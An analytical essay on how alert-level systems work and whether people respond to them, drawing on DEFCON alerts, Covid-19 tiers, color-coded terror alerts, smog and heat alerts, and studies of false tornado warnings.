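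The Soviet Union could see at least part of the alert. *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management* (Sagan, 1985) describes how SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, used an uncoded channel to tell crews how serious the situation was. He did this without asking Washington, while Kennedy was trying to control what Khrushchev heard. The Soviets had already canceled leave and raised their own forces' alert level on October 23, though not as high as the Americans. Norris thinks the crisis would have been more dangerous later in the Cold War, when each side's forces reacted more closely to the other's and sensible precautions on both sides could have led to war.

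### The worldwide alert of October 1973

American officials meant the 1973 alert as a message to the Soviet Union. Egypt and Syria had attacked Israel on October 6, but Israel had recovered and was about to destroy an encircled Egyptian army. At 9:35 p.m. on October 24, the Soviet ambassador read Henry Kissinger a letter from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposing that the two superpowers enforce a ceasefire together. Brezhnev wrote that the Soviet Union might act alone if the Americans refused.

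Kissinger, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser, met with Defense Secretary James Schlesinger and a few other officials at the White House about an hour later, according to *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, from the U.S. Department of Defense. They had reasons to take the threat seriously. Seven Soviet airborne divisions were on alert, and the Soviet airlift of supplies had suddenly stopped, possibly to prepare the planes to carry troops. Declassified CIA papers, reported by the news agency JTA, show that American intelligence also suspected a Soviet shipment of nuclear weapons to Egypt. President Nixon, who was distraught over the Watergate scandal, was asleep upstairs, and nobody woke him.

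At 11:41 p.m., Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, ordered American forces around the world to DEFCON 3. The military canceled leave and training, and SAC readied more than a thousand aircraft. The group also moved two aircraft carriers, recalled 75 bombers from Guam and alerted the 82nd Airborne Division, in case the Soviets didn't notice the new alert level.

The order required crews to work through a checklist. Bruce Blair was on duty in an underground missile control center in Montana when the coded message arrived. He told Smithsonian magazine that the two officers on duty checked it with the other control centers and made sure the blast doors were closed. Each then opened a safe, took out a launch key and a code card, and laid them on the console, where they stayed until the alert ended. Having them out would save a little time in a war, and it meant an officer didn't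 have to remember a padlock combination under stress. On Guam, Captain Steve Winkle's crew thought it was another exercise until the briefing. They then prepared two extra nuclear-armed bombers for other crews and stood by with a third.

Kissinger wanted the Soviets to notice the alert but hoped to keep it from the American public. Schlesinger thought this was absurd, because air defense relied heavily on reservists, whose families would learn why they were being called up. By morning Kissinger was hearing the details on the radio. NATO allies, of whom only Britain had been consulted, were furious. Reporters asked whether the alert was a distraction from Watergate. Burr (2009) found that the Air Force was still refusing to acknowledge the alert 36 years later, even though *The New York Times* had explained the five levels to its readers at the time.

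The Soviets noticed the alert at once. The Americans had misunderstood Brezhnev's threat to intervene, which was a bluff. Some of his colleagues wanted to mobilize in reply, but Brezhnev refused, saying of Nixon, "Let him cool down and explain the nuclear alert first."

No Soviet troops went to Egypt, and Kissinger told Schlesinger that the alert had been a success. Burr and Kimball call it an overreaction. Both judgments are understandable, since the officials had worrying evidence and only a few hours, but evidence from the Soviet side suggests that the troops would have stayed away anyway and that the outcome depended a good deal on Brezhnev's temper. If he had taken the advice to mobilize, the Americans would have had much stronger evidence for their fears.

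Even lowering the level could send a message. When Schlesinger asked about ending the alert on October 25, after the Security Council had voted for a new ceasefire, Kissinger wanted to wait until midnight so that the alert wouldn't look like a pressure tactic.

An earlier alert was too subtle to convey much. In October 1969 Nixon secretly raised the readiness of nuclear forces, hoping to worry the Soviets into helping to end the Vietnam War. They gave no help, and according to Burr and Kimball, they may have found the activity pointless or not credible because there was no crisis between the superpowers at the time. In *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, Sagan and the historian Jeremi Suri found that the president's orders were "often honored only in part". Some officers resisted them, while others carried them out with extra vigor where that suited their own organization. So a binding order makes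 action much more likely, but a president can't assume that every unit will carry it out as intended.

### The strain of staying ready

Long alerts are hard on people and equipment, and even short ones can be exhausting. Ed MacNeil, who flew an FB-111 bomber from New Hampshire, got the call at 1:30 a.m. on October 25, 1973. The two-man crew received secret war orders at 7 a.m., and nobody was allowed to be alone with them. Until the bomber was ready that evening, neither man could sleep or even go to the bathroom without the other. MacNeil had slept less than two hours in the previous 36 and might have had to fly a heavily loaded plane to another base in bad weather. The security rule made sense by itself, but during the alert it left two very tired men responsible for a nuclear bomber.

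For years SAC also kept some armed bombers in the air around the clock, so that a surprise attack couldn't destroy them on the ground. Planes crashed and crews dropped bombs by mistake. The United States ended the practice in 1968, the day after a bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland, and contaminated the area with plutonium. The bombers then waited on runways until President George H. W. Bush took them off high alert in 1991.

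The US military has a separate scale, the force protection conditions, for protecting its bases from terrorists. It runs from Normal through Alpha, Bravo and Charlie to Delta, and each level comes with measures such as more identity checks or vehicle searches. According to the official definitions, a long spell at Charlie may create hardship for personnel, and Delta is not meant to last. Bravo is easier to live with, which is partly why it can last a very long time. Northern Command raised bases across the United States to Bravo in May 2015, and many were still at that level years later. Extra guards at a gate cost money every day, but there seems to be no good public measurement of whether they became less attentive.

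These permanent levels resemble the American color system, which never dropped below yellow. SAC treated DEFCON 4 as normal for much of the Cold War, so in practice it used only four of the five levels. This is less of a problem for a binding scale than for a public warning, because the crews on duty still have their checklists, but they have fewer measures left to add when the danger increases.

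### Covid-19 tiers backed by law

Covid-19 tiers imposed measures on whole populations, who had not rehearsed them and had no commanding officer. Unlike nuclear alerts, the tiers also give researchers many changes of level to study, with infections counted before and after.

Italy introduced its tiers on November 6, 2020, as a second wave of infections was filling hospitals. The health minister assigned each region a color using indicators that included how fast the virus was spreading and how full hospitals were. In yellow regions, restaurants closed at 6 p.m. and people had to be home by 10. In orange regions, restaurants could serve only takeout, and people could not leave their town without a good reason. In red regions, most shops closed and people largely had to stay home.

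*Impact of tiered restrictions on human activities and the epidemiology of the second wave of COVID-19 in Italy* (Manica, Guzzetta and colleagues, 2021) combined national case records with data on people's movements. Visits to places outside the home fell further with each tier. An epidemic shrinks when the reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects, stays below 1. The study's estimates averaged about 0.95 to 1.02 in yellow areas, 0.80 to 0.93 in orange and 0.74 to 0.83 in red. The researchers estimated that lower transmission prevented about 36 percent of the hospital admissions that would otherwise have occurred between November 6 and 25.

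The order of the colors is what one would expect if the rules worked, but regions weren't assigned colors at random. A region turned red because its epidemic was severe, and people who read about full hospitals may have stayed home out of fear without being told to. The study can't fully separate the effect of that fear from the effect of the closures.

England's first tiers had less effect. From October 14, 2020, Tier 2 banned people from meeting other households indoors, and Tier 3 also closed pubs that didn't serve meals. Davies, Barnard and colleagues (2021), in *Association of tiered restrictions and a second lockdown with COVID-19 deaths and hospital admissions in England*, fitted an epidemic model to hospital and death data, phone mobility records and surveys of daily contacts. They estimated that Tier 2 reduced transmission by about 2 percent and Tier 3 by about 10 percent. The government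 replaced the tiers with a national lockdown on November 5. The tiers were as binding as Italy's, but schools, shops and most workplaces stayed open, so people had fewer restrictions to follow.

New Zealand's four levels were stricter at the top. The government announced the scale on March 21, 2020, and four days later the country was at Level 4, with almost everyone confined to home except for essential work, shopping and exercise. *COVID-19 in New Zealand and the impact of the national response* (Jefferies, French and colleagues, 2020) covers all 1,503 cases recorded by mid-May. New infections peaked at 8.5 per million people per day during the ten days when the government was rapidly tightening its rules, then fell to 3.2 early in the lockdown and much lower after that. The study describes one outbreak with no comparison group, and most cases were travelers or linked to travelers, so closing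 the border clearly mattered too.

In August 2020, New Zealand's High Court ruled that the general instruction to stay home had been justified but had no proper legal basis for the first nine days of Level 4. Most people had stayed home during those days, but the prime minister and the police had told them it was compulsory. Their compliance is therefore better evidence that people obey what they believe is the law than that they would have followed an alert level alone.

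An American study comes closer to separating the effect of rules from the effect of fear, although it did not look at tiers. In *Fear, lockdown, and diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2021) used cellphone records to compare visits to similar businesses on either side of local borders where only one side was under a stay-at-home order. Customer traffic fell by 60 percentage points in the spring of 2020, and legal restrictions explained only 7 of those points. The comparison may understate the orders' influence, because an order in one county can alarm people in the next. The finding also comes from the first weeks of the pandemic, when people were unusually frightened. A government might need legal rules more in the tenth month, when people still know about the danger but are tired of acting on it.

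The evidence therefore doesn't support crediting the law with the whole drop in contacts after a level rose. Legal force probably mattered most for things people can't easily do voluntarily. A restaurant owner who closes alone loses customers to the place next door, and an employee can't stay home if the boss wants the office open.

### Predictable action and its price

The main benefits of binding people to set actions at each level are speed and predictability. In October 1973, missile officers across the country put their keys on their consoles without first asking how credible the threat to Egypt was. Under the American color system, by contrast, 60 to 80 percent of state and local organizations in a survey cited by Shapiro and Cohen wanted to know more about the type, place or timing of a threat. Shapiro and Cohen proposed negotiating the measures in advance, which would have brought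 the system closer to DEFCON in this respect.

But officials who raise an alert level to get one measure also get the others attached to it. In the first hours after the attacks of September 11, 2001, military leaders went to DEFCON 3 because it was the fastest way to secure the perimeters of their bases, though they knew the level was poorly suited to hijacked airliners. The order also put bomber and missile bases on short-notice alert, closed the blast doors of NORAD's mountain headquarters and set off routines that restricted the movements of the president and vice president.

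Errors also do more harm when a level obliges people to act. If an informational level is wrong for a week, most people will barely notice. But when faulty data put Lombardy, Italy's most populous region, at red for a week in January 2021, thousands of shops closed unnecessarily. The regional government and the national health institute blamed each other for the error.

The people who would bear the costs of a higher alert level therefore have good reason to oppose it. In October 2020, leaders in Greater Manchester resisted Tier 3 for more than a week while they negotiated over support for workers and businesses. The talks broke down with the two sides about £5 million apart, and the government imposed the tier anyway. The mayor had a reasonable case, since closing pubs without compensation would put much of the cost on low-paid staff. But the virus kept spreading during the talks, and agreeing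 on compensation before anyone needed the tier would have removed much of the reason for delay.

Governments sometimes act early even when it is expensive. On August 17, 2021, New Zealand found a single Covid-19 case in the community and put the whole country into Level 4 that night. Its leaders had already decided that a short lockdown would cost less than a long one, and most of the public had seen the approach work the year before. But the lockdown lasted much longer than the government first announced, and most restrictions in Auckland didn't end for more than three months.

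## Whether people act when the level rises

Most public alerts are advisory, so their effect depends on what people do when the level rises. Some researchers have surveyed people, mostly about the American color-coded terror alerts. Others have counted crimes, zoo visitors or hospital patients on days with and without an alert. The counts are usually better evidence, because people may overstate how careful they were when answering a survey.

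### Who knew the color

In July 2002, four months after the color-coded advisory began, only 22 percent of 900 registered voters could name the current level, according to Fox News' *Poll* (2002). The government raised the level to orange the following February, and within days the same polling firm found that 84 percent knew the level, according to Roll Call's *Warning System Hasn’t Caused Too Much Terror* (2003). Before the first poll the level had always been yellow, so there had been little news about it. People seem to notice a change in the level much more than the level itself.

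Many people never learned the scale. In January 2011, after nearly nine years of color-coded alerts, 62 percent of voters knew that red was the highest level, according to Rasmussen Reports' *53% Support Decision to Abandon Color-Coded Threat Alerts*. Another 17 percent picked orange, the highest level that had ever applied to the whole country. Knight's *Alert Status Red* (2005) surveyed people across Arkansas in the spring of 2004 and found fairly low awareness of the system. White respondents with more education knew the most about it.

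Some people also thought the danger was greater than the government said. Eisenman, Glik and colleagues (2009), in *Terrorism-Related Fear and Avoidance Behavior in a Multiethnic Urban Population*, surveyed Los Angeles County by telephone between October 2004 and January 2005, when the level there was yellow. They asked people, in six languages, what color the country's alert level was, how often they worried about attacks and how often they avoided activities because of terrorism. People were more likely to name too high a color if they were African American, Latino, Chinese American or Korean American, were not US citizens, or had a disability or a mental illness. The same groups also worried more and avoided activities more often.

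The survey reached 2,588 households. Eisenman, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, later reported that 1 percent of whites had avoided activities because of terrorism, compared with 8 percent of Latinos and 13 percent of Korean Americans. Differences in gender, education and income did not explain these gaps.

People who wrongly believed that the level was orange or red also reported more fear and avoidance, and in a conference paper Eisenman and colleagues suggested that the alert system might be adding to the fear. The fear could also have come first, since a frightened person who doesn't know the color will probably guess a high one. A single survey can't show which came first. Either way, these people were giving up some of their normal activities when the actual level was yellow, at which the government didn't ask anyone to stay home.

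### What people did about an orange alert

The orange alert of February 2003 is the best documented. The government raised the level on February 7, and on February 19 Tom Ridge suggested several steps households could take. A week later, Gallup (2003) asked 1,002 adults whether and when they had taken them.

| Precaution | Had it in place | Did it in the previous two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Safe room in the house | 38% | 9% |
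| Stockpile of food and water | 60% | 8% |
| Contact person outside the area | 46% | 8% |
| Radio with fresh batteries | 72% | 7% |
| First aid kit | 78% | 2% |

Gallup concluded that the alert had little effect. That conclusion is fair for the typical household, although 9 percent of American adults was close to 20 million people. The numbers were small partly because many people already owned a radio and a first aid kit.

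A Harvard survey the next month, during another orange alert, had similar results. In *Readiness*, Blendon, Benson and colleagues (2003) found that 78 percent of adults took the alerts seriously and 31 percent said they took more precautions during them. But only 14 percent had bought anything because of the alerts, 12 percent had made an evacuation plan and 4 percent had practiced one. In the February poll that Roll Call described, 90 percent said they had gone about their lives as usual. Calls to a police hotline in New Jersey didn't rise significantly during alerts either.

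Many people who took the alerts seriously did little, partly because they didn't understand the advice. Blendon and colleagues found that 44 percent were not sure what officials meant by an evacuation plan, and 61 percent had never heard the phrase "shelter in place", which means staying in a sealed room until the danger passes. Others doubted the advice would work. Of those who had heard the government's recommendations, 38 percent thought there was nothing they could do to survive an attack.

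Many people also took the alert seriously but thought it did not apply to them. In Gallup's polling, 33 percent said this about the February alert, while another 28 percent said it was not serious. Thinking it did not apply was sensible for a family in a small town, since the alert was nationwide and named no target. Inaction therefore doesn't prove that people disbelieved the warning.

The alert may have had more effect on people who were already anxious. CBS News' *Poll*, from early 2003, found that 17 percent of Americans were less willing to fly, about half the share just after September 11. People unnerved by the raised alert were three times more likely than others to avoid air travel. But war with Iraq was also approaching, and nervous people might have avoided flying without any alert.

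A larger survey in 2007 and 2008 asked what American households had done since the September 11 attacks, and why. *Who Prepares for Terrorism?* (Bourque, Mileti and colleagues, 2012) found that few had prepared or avoided activities only because of terrorism. Most also had other reasons, such as storms or earthquakes. People with high incomes reported more preparation, while people with low incomes, African Americans and Hispanics reported more avoidance. Money may explain some of this, since people need spare cash to stock up on supplies but usually not to avoid crowds.

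### Crime in Washington during orange alerts

The clearest measured response to the color-coded terror alerts comes from *Using Terror Alert Levels to Estimate the Effect of Police on Crime*, by the economists Klick and Tabarrok (2005), whose main question was whether more police reduce crime. This is hard to study because cities with a lot of crime tend to hire a lot of police, which can make it look as though police cause crime. Klick and Tabarrok needed a case in which police numbers changed for a reason unrelated to ordinary crime, and the terror alerts in Washington provided one.

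The advisory did not bind the city's police, but they had a routine for orange alerts. They added patrols, lengthened shifts, opened a joint command center and switched on cameras around the National Mall, the area of museums and monuments near Congress. Klick and Tabarrok heard unofficially that the police replaced three 8-hour shifts with two 12-hour ones, which would put 50 percent more officers on duty at any time. The department would not confirm or deny this.

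Klick and Tabarrok compared daily crime reports from March 2002 to July 2003, a period of 506 days with four orange alerts. The city averaged 110 crimes a day.

| What they counted | Change on orange days |
|---|---|
| All crime in the city | Down about 7 a day, or 6.6% |
| All crime in the National Mall district | Down 2.6 a day, or about 15% |
| All crime in each of the other six districts | Down 0.6 a day on average, which could be chance |
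| Theft of and from cars, Mall district | Down 43% |
| Burglary, Mall district | Down 15% |
| Violent crime | No change |
| Midday subway passengers | Down less than 3%, which could be chance |

The pattern is consistent with police causing the drop. Crime fell most where the police had most to guard, and the biggest fall was in street crimes, which a patrol or a camera can deter. If bad weather had kept thieves indoors during the alerts, it would have done so all over the city. After Klick and Tabarrok subtracted the change in the other districts, there was still a drop near the Mall of two crimes a day, or about 12 percent.

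Some of the details are less solid. The 43 percent figure seems to be calculated from the average number of car crimes on alert days. Measured from an ordinary day, the fall would be closer to 30 percent. Klick and Tabarrok also count fewer days for the first two alerts than the Congressional Research Service does. If some days are misclassified, the error would probably hide part of the effect rather than create one.

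The study shows that an institution with a standing plan responded to a change in alert color, but it does not show that the public did. Visitors were apparently not frightened away from Washington, since the number of midday subway passengers, who are mostly tourists, did not fall noticeably. Hotels were, if anything, slightly fuller on alert days.

Some institutions reacted less strongly. Fifteen federal agencies, for which the advisory was binding, told the GAO that their security was already high, so for orange alerts they mostly strengthened existing measures. The city police were free to ignore the advisory, but they may have changed more because they had more security left to add.

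### Smog alerts and the zoo

Air pollution alerts offer better tests of how the public responds, because cities issue many of them and a measured quantity triggers them. Neidell's *Information, Avoidance Behavior, and Health* (2008) studied smog alerts in Los Angeles from 1989 to 1997. The alerts advised children and the elderly to stay indoors and everyone else to avoid strenuous exercise outside. Neidell used daily attendance at two outdoor attractions, the Los Angeles Zoo and the Griffith Park Observatory, to see whether people followed the advice.

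Neidell used regression discontinuity, a method that compares days just above a trigger with days just below it. Comparing all alert days with all other days would have been misleading, because smog forms in hot, sunny weather, which also affects zoo attendance. California required an alert when the forecast for ozone, the main irritant in smog, reached 0.20 parts per million. Days with forecasts of 0.19 and 0.20 have almost the same air and weather, but only those at 0.20 have an alert. If attendance drops suddenly at 0.20, instead of declining gradually as the air gets worse, the alert is the likely cause.

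The method works only if nothing else changes at the trigger. Neidell found no jump there in the weather or the measured pollution, but attendance fell by 6 percent at one attraction and 13 percent at the other. It fell more among children and the elderly, the people the alerts were mainly for.

Attendance figures don't show where people went instead, and some may have gone to the beach. Time diaries, in which Americans record what they do all day, show that people spent about 21 minutes less on vigorous outdoor activities on days with air quality alerts, a drop of 18 percent. "Vigorous" is defined broadly here and includes walking and gardening. The elderly cut back the most.

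Pollution alerts in Sydney also reduced bicycle traffic, by 14 to 35 percent, according to a study cited by Dai, Qian and colleagues (2026) in *Significant benefits of pollution alerts for cleaner air and better health*. *The Effects of Particulate Matter Alert on Urban Park Visitation in Seoul* found that park visits were 11.8 percent lower when the alert level was "bad" than when it was "normal", and that bad air had no such effect before the alerts began.

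An earlier Korean study found no change in visits to royal palaces and the national museum. The Seoul researchers suggested that people will skip a walk in the park but not an outing they have already planned. That seems plausible, though a museum is also a reasonable place to go when the air outside is bad.

These responses are moderate, and most people still went to the zoo. They also apply mainly to the first day of a warning, since the response to smog faded when alerts came on consecutive days.

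### Whether air quality alerts improve health

Ozone breaks down quickly indoors, so even a few hours inside can protect people's health. Neidell found that, at the same ozone level, children and the elderly had fewer hospital stays for asthma when the public had information about the smog, including alerts.

An effective alert can make people underestimate the danger it warns about. If parents respond to pollution warnings by keeping their children indoors on the worst days, those days look less dangerous than they are. When Neidell took the warnings into account, the estimated effect of ozone on children's asthma rose by about 160 percent.

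Toronto's air pollution alerts had weaker results. Public Health Ontario's *Air pollution alerts without enforceable actions may be inadequate* (2018) describes a study in which Hong Chen and other researchers followed the health records of about 2.6 million residents from 2003 to 2012. They estimated that an alert reduced emergency visits for asthma by about 25 percent, or 4.7 visits per million people per day, but found no reduction in deaths from heart or lung disease or in hospital visits for heart disease.

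Chen and colleagues tested so many outcomes that they could not rule out chance as the explanation for the asthma result. They also had no data on whether anyone had stayed indoors. They suggested that people with serious heart or lung disease already spend most of their time inside, so the advice changes little for the people most likely to die. The city issued alerts on 62 days based on forecasts, but pollution passed the trigger on only 41 days, so at least a third of the alerts were false alarms.

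South Korea's alerts seem to have had a larger effect. *Bounds, Benefits, and Bad Air* also compares days near the trigger, and finds that an alert reduced spending on young people's respiratory care by 30 percent and on adults' cardiovascular care by 23 percent. It estimates that the system's benefits are at least seven times its costs. But spending is an imperfect measure of health, because people who stay home during an alert may also put off seeing a doctor, which would lower spending even if their health didn't improve.

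Chinese cities issue yellow, orange and red air pollution alerts that trigger temporary factory shutdowns, construction bans and traffic restrictions. Dai and colleagues studied 57 northern cities from 2018 to 2022. They trained a computer model on data from days without alerts to predict how dirty the air would otherwise have been, then compared its predictions with measurements taken during alerts. Particle pollution was 20 to 40 percent lower than predicted, and they estimated that the cleaner air prevented about 54,000 early deaths.

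Dai and colleagues calculated those deaths from the drop in pollution rather than counting them directly. They estimated the drop with a model that had to predict very dirty days after learning from cleaner ones. They corrected for that problem, and the drop was largest in cities with heavy industry, as one would expect if the shutdowns were responsible. Still, legal force is not enough if a rule targets too little of the pollution or people get around it. An analysis that Dai and colleagues cite found no significant drop in particles from India's "odd-even" scheme, which keeps cars off the road on alternate days according to their license plates.

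### Why heat alerts have a mixed record

Heat alerts in the United States have often made no measurable difference to deaths, even though conditions seem to favor them. The danger is local and lasts a few days, and the advice to drink water and find somewhere cool is simple.

*Effectiveness of National Weather Service heat alerts in preventing mortality* (Weinberger et al., 2018) compared death rates on days with and without heat alerts in 20 American cities from 2001 to 2006. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, so a city may have an alert on one day and none on another that is just as hot. Across all the cities, the death rate was 0.5 percent lower on days with an alert, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

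Philadelphia was the exception, with a death rate 4.4 percent lower on alert days. If the alerts were the cause, that would mean about 45 fewer deaths a year, with a plausible range of 3 to 84. Philadelphia Magazine's *Philly’s Heat Warning System Saved 45 Lives Last Year* points out that an alert there also triggers city-level protocols. That may be why the city did better, but when researchers test 20 cities, one can easily stand out by chance.

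Later American data, covering about 92,000 local heat alert days between 2006 and 2016, are no more encouraging. Among people aged 65 and older on Medicare, the federal health insurance program, deaths were no less common on those days than on equally hot days without an alert, and hospital stays for heat stroke were about 9 percent more common.

A rise in patients during an alert doesn't necessarily mean the alert has failed. Lusher and Ruberg (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen Illness*, found that Japan's heat alerts increased recorded cases of heat stroke by 17 percent. They concluded that the increase came from more reporting rather than riskier behavior. Luque-García, Enaworu and colleagues (2026), in *Heat alerts and emergency department utilization*, found a similar pattern in San Diego County, where heat-related emergency visits were 22 percent higher with an advisory and 36 percent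 higher with a warning, the more serious alert. An alert might send a dizzy person to the hospital in time, or remind a doctor to consider heat as the cause. But alert days may also be harder on the body than their peak temperature suggests, for instance if the nights stay hot.

Germany's results were better. In *Are Heat Warnings Effective?*, Linsenmeier, Savazzi and Wenz (2025) also used forecasting errors to compare similar days with and without warnings, and found that heat raised the death rate less on days with warnings. *The effectiveness of heat prevention plans in reducing heat-related mortality across Europe* covers 102 places in 14 countries between 1990 and 2019, and links heat plans as a whole to 25 percent fewer deaths from extreme heat.

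A heat plan usually includes much more than an alert, so a plan's results don't show how much the alert contributed. *Lethal Heat and Humidity Events*, a review, lists this among the main difficulties in evaluating heat plans. The studies also often use weak methods. *Evaluating the socioeconomic benefits of heat-health warning systems* counts 23 studies of health outcomes, only four of which used a design meant to establish cause and effect. Most of the others compared the years before and after a system began, and air conditioning, medical care and the population may also have changed between those periods.

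### What makes people act

Smog alerts changed people's behavior more clearly than color-coded terror alerts did, but the two systems differed in almost every way. A smog alert came with a specific request that was easy to follow, and it applied to a named area for a day at a time. An orange terror alert could cover the whole country for weeks. No study has changed one of these features while keeping the rest the same, so it is hard to say how much each one matters.

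Specific advice can't be enough, because few people followed Ridge's suggestions in February 2003, which were specific and fairly cheap. People also need to believe that the action will protect them. It is easy to see how staying indoors reduces exposure to smog, but much harder to see how a radio with fresh batteries would help against a bomb in a distant city.

The case for local alerts is fairly strong. A third of Americans said the February alert was serious but did not apply to them, and Los Angeles residents could not as easily say that about the air outside. The case for short alerts is weaker, at least for institutions. Washington's police kept up their extra patrols through an alert of about a month, though overtime makes that expensive. Households might stop responding much sooner.

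Heat alerts suggest that the effect of an alert also depends on how much people can find out for themselves. People know when it is very hot without an alert, so comparing equally hot days with and without alerts may show little effect even if people take care on both. Ozone is harder to judge without a forecast, so people learn something new from an alert. They also learned something new from terror alerts, but it was too vague to use.

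People also differ in their ability to respond. A family can easily put off a trip to the zoo, but an elderly person who lives alone in a hot apartment may believe a heat alert and still have nowhere cooler to go. This is the best argument for having an institution prepared to open a cooling center or send someone to check on people. The results from Washington, northern China and Europe's heat plans all support it, although only the Washington study was mainly about people carrying out a routine they already had.

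Reaching people individually may also help. *Evaluation of community-based heat adaptation interventions*, a review of local heat programs, found only one randomized trial of heat warnings. In that trial, selected people received automated phone messages, after which they knew more about protecting themselves from the heat and took more steps to do so.

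## Whether repeated and false warnings wear out the public

Smog alerts kept some people away from the Los Angeles Zoo, but mainly on the first day of a warning. Forecasters worry a lot about responses fading like this. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) report in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* that many weather safety professionals compare frequent false alarms to the boy who cried wolf.

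But disbelief is only one cause of alert fatigue. Habituation and the effort of responding can wear people down even if every alarm is correct. An agency that blames disbelief alone might cut its false alarms, and so miss more real events, without reducing fatigue.

### Smog alerts on consecutive days

The best evidence on the burden of responding comes from *Days of Haze* (Graff Zivin and Neidell, 2008). The paper uses the same zoo and observatory records as Neidell's earlier study, and the same comparison of days near the trigger, but separates alerts that followed an ordinary day from alerts that followed another alert. Both kinds were common enough to compare, because 41 percent of alerts were followed by another the next day. The analysis also adjusts for weather, measured pollution, day of the week and time of year.

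| Alert | Zoo attendance | Observatory attendance |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Down 15% | Down 8% |
| Second day in a row | Down 5%, which could be chance | No change |
| Third day in a row | Up 1%, which could be chance | Down 5%, which could be chance |
| New alert after a one-day break | Down 18% | Up 5%, which could be chance |

At the zoo, the response to alerts had mostly disappeared by the second day in a row, but it returned after a single day without one. The growing difficulty of postponing a trip explains this better than disbelief does. Putting off a visit for one day is easy, but putting it off again may mean missing it altogether, especially for tourists who are about to fly home. A day without an alert lets people make the trip they postponed, after which they can more easily stay in again. If a family had instead stopped trusting the forecasters on Tuesday, a Wednesday without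 an alert would give them little reason to trust the forecasters again on Thursday.

The differences between visitors fit this account too. Members of the zoo association, who mostly lived nearby and could easily come another day, responded as strongly on the second day as on the first, and ignored the alert only on the third. The response faded less among the elderly and children under two, who had the most to gain from staying indoors, than among other adults. These estimates for smaller groups are imprecise, though.

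The results are less clear than the table suggests. The last two rows come from a model that follows alerts over three days, in which zoo attendance was still down 12 percent on the second day. The effect at the zoo may therefore have taken a day longer to fade than the main result implies. The observatory showed no recovery after a break, perhaps because it was open in the evening, when lower ozone gives people less reason to stay away.

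The press may also have given less attention to the second day of an alert. Graff Zivin and Neidell thought this unlikely, since coverage would have had to drop on the second day and recover after a break. That doesn't seem so unlikely to me, because an alert that returns is news again. Habituation can also wear off after a pause. The study is therefore good evidence against disbelief as the explanation, but it can't fully separate the burden of responding from a drop in attention. In *The Dynamics of Air Pollution Impacts*, Neidell (2017) still favors burden as the explanation, and takes the fading response as a sign that avoiding pollution is more burdensome than it might seem.

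If people will stay in for only one day, the agency might do better to choose which day. Graff Zivin and Neidell suggested checking the forecast for both days and issuing the alert only on the worse one. People would give up no more time outdoors than they do now, and they would be indoors when the air was dirtiest. But someone with severe asthma, who would have stayed in on both days, would get no alert on the less polluted day even though it was also above the trigger.

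*The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings from 1996 to 2004, when each warning covered a whole county. It values that time at $2.7 billion a year. The time that sheltering takes may be one reason some people under a warning don't do it.

### Four studies of false tornado alarms

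Tornado warnings are a better test of the cry-wolf effect. The US National Weather Service issues them when a tornado seems imminent or somebody has seen one, and tells people in the area to take shelter at once. It then checks whether a tornado touched down in the warned area while the warning was in effect. About three-quarters of warnings are false alarms, but that share varies by place, so researchers can test whether people respond less where it is higher.

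In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) studied deaths and injuries from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, other things being equal. An increase of one standard deviation in the false alarm ratio, roughly the gap between a typical area and one with a fairly high ratio, was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 percent more expected injuries. The result held when they measured the ratio over different areas and periods.

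These are large effects on the outcome that matters most. But casualty records don't show whether anyone ignored a warning. Some places may have both more false alarms and more deaths for another reason, such as storms that are hard to read on radar. A statistical model can adjust only for measured differences.

Ripberger, Silva and colleagues studied whether errors reduce trust. Their conference abstract, *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2013), describes an internet survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions, which they matched with the Weather Service's records. The full paper, *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015), found that people who thought the warnings were inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less, and that people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would protect themselves. Those perceptions of accuracy depended partly on the area's actual record. Together,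 these results cover each step of the cry-wolf effect, from errors to lower trust to inaction, but the evidence for the last step is what people said they would do if they received a hypothetical warning.

Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned households in counties that had just had a tornado or a tornado warning and asked what people had actually done. They completed 804 interviews after 17 events, usually within a few weeks of the event. People in counties with a higher false alarm ratio were less likely to have taken any protective action. Trainor and colleagues estimate that if half the people act in one county, about 45 percent would act in a similar county with a ratio 10 percentage points higher. The effect on taking shelter was larger.

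Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a tornado warning. Their four online surveys in the summer of 2016 covered about 4,000 adults in 12 southeastern states, including almost 1,000 who lived in mobile homes, where tornadoes are especially deadly.

| Study | What it measured | Result |
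|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Tornado deaths and injuries, 1986–2004 | More casualties where the false alarm ratio was higher |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Perceived accuracy, trust and response to an imaginary warning | Less trust and less intended action among people who saw more errors |
| Trainor and colleagues | Reported action after 17 recent events | Less action where the actual ratio was higher; perceived ratio made no difference |
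| Lim and colleagues | Reported action in four surveys | Actual ratio made no clear difference; slightly more action among people who perceived a higher ratio |

Chance doesn't easily explain the disagreement between the last two. A calculation from the published statistics suggests that the same 10-point rise in Lim and colleagues' surveys might, at most, lower the share who act from 50 percent to about 48 percent, and might well raise it.

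The smaller study has some weaknesses that could have produced a false result. Its 804 respondents lived in only 17 counties, so anything else that differed between those counties could look like an effect of false alarms. The events also varied widely, from violent tornadoes in some counties to warnings in Denver and Tulsa that were themselves false alarms, and people may do more when the sky looks terrifying. Only 11 percent of the households the researchers tried to reach responded, and 31 percent of the respondents were over 65, compared with 13 percent of the counties' residents. Trainor and colleagues urged "significant caution" about the result.

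Lim and colleagues had a larger sample than Trainor and colleagues but poorer information about behavior. They asked people to recall whether they had acted after an alert, which could have been long before, whereas Trainor and colleagues asked about a specific recent day. About 30 percent of Lim and colleagues' respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false. If nearly everyone in a region has seen mostly false alarms, comparing its counties may not show the effect of false alarms.

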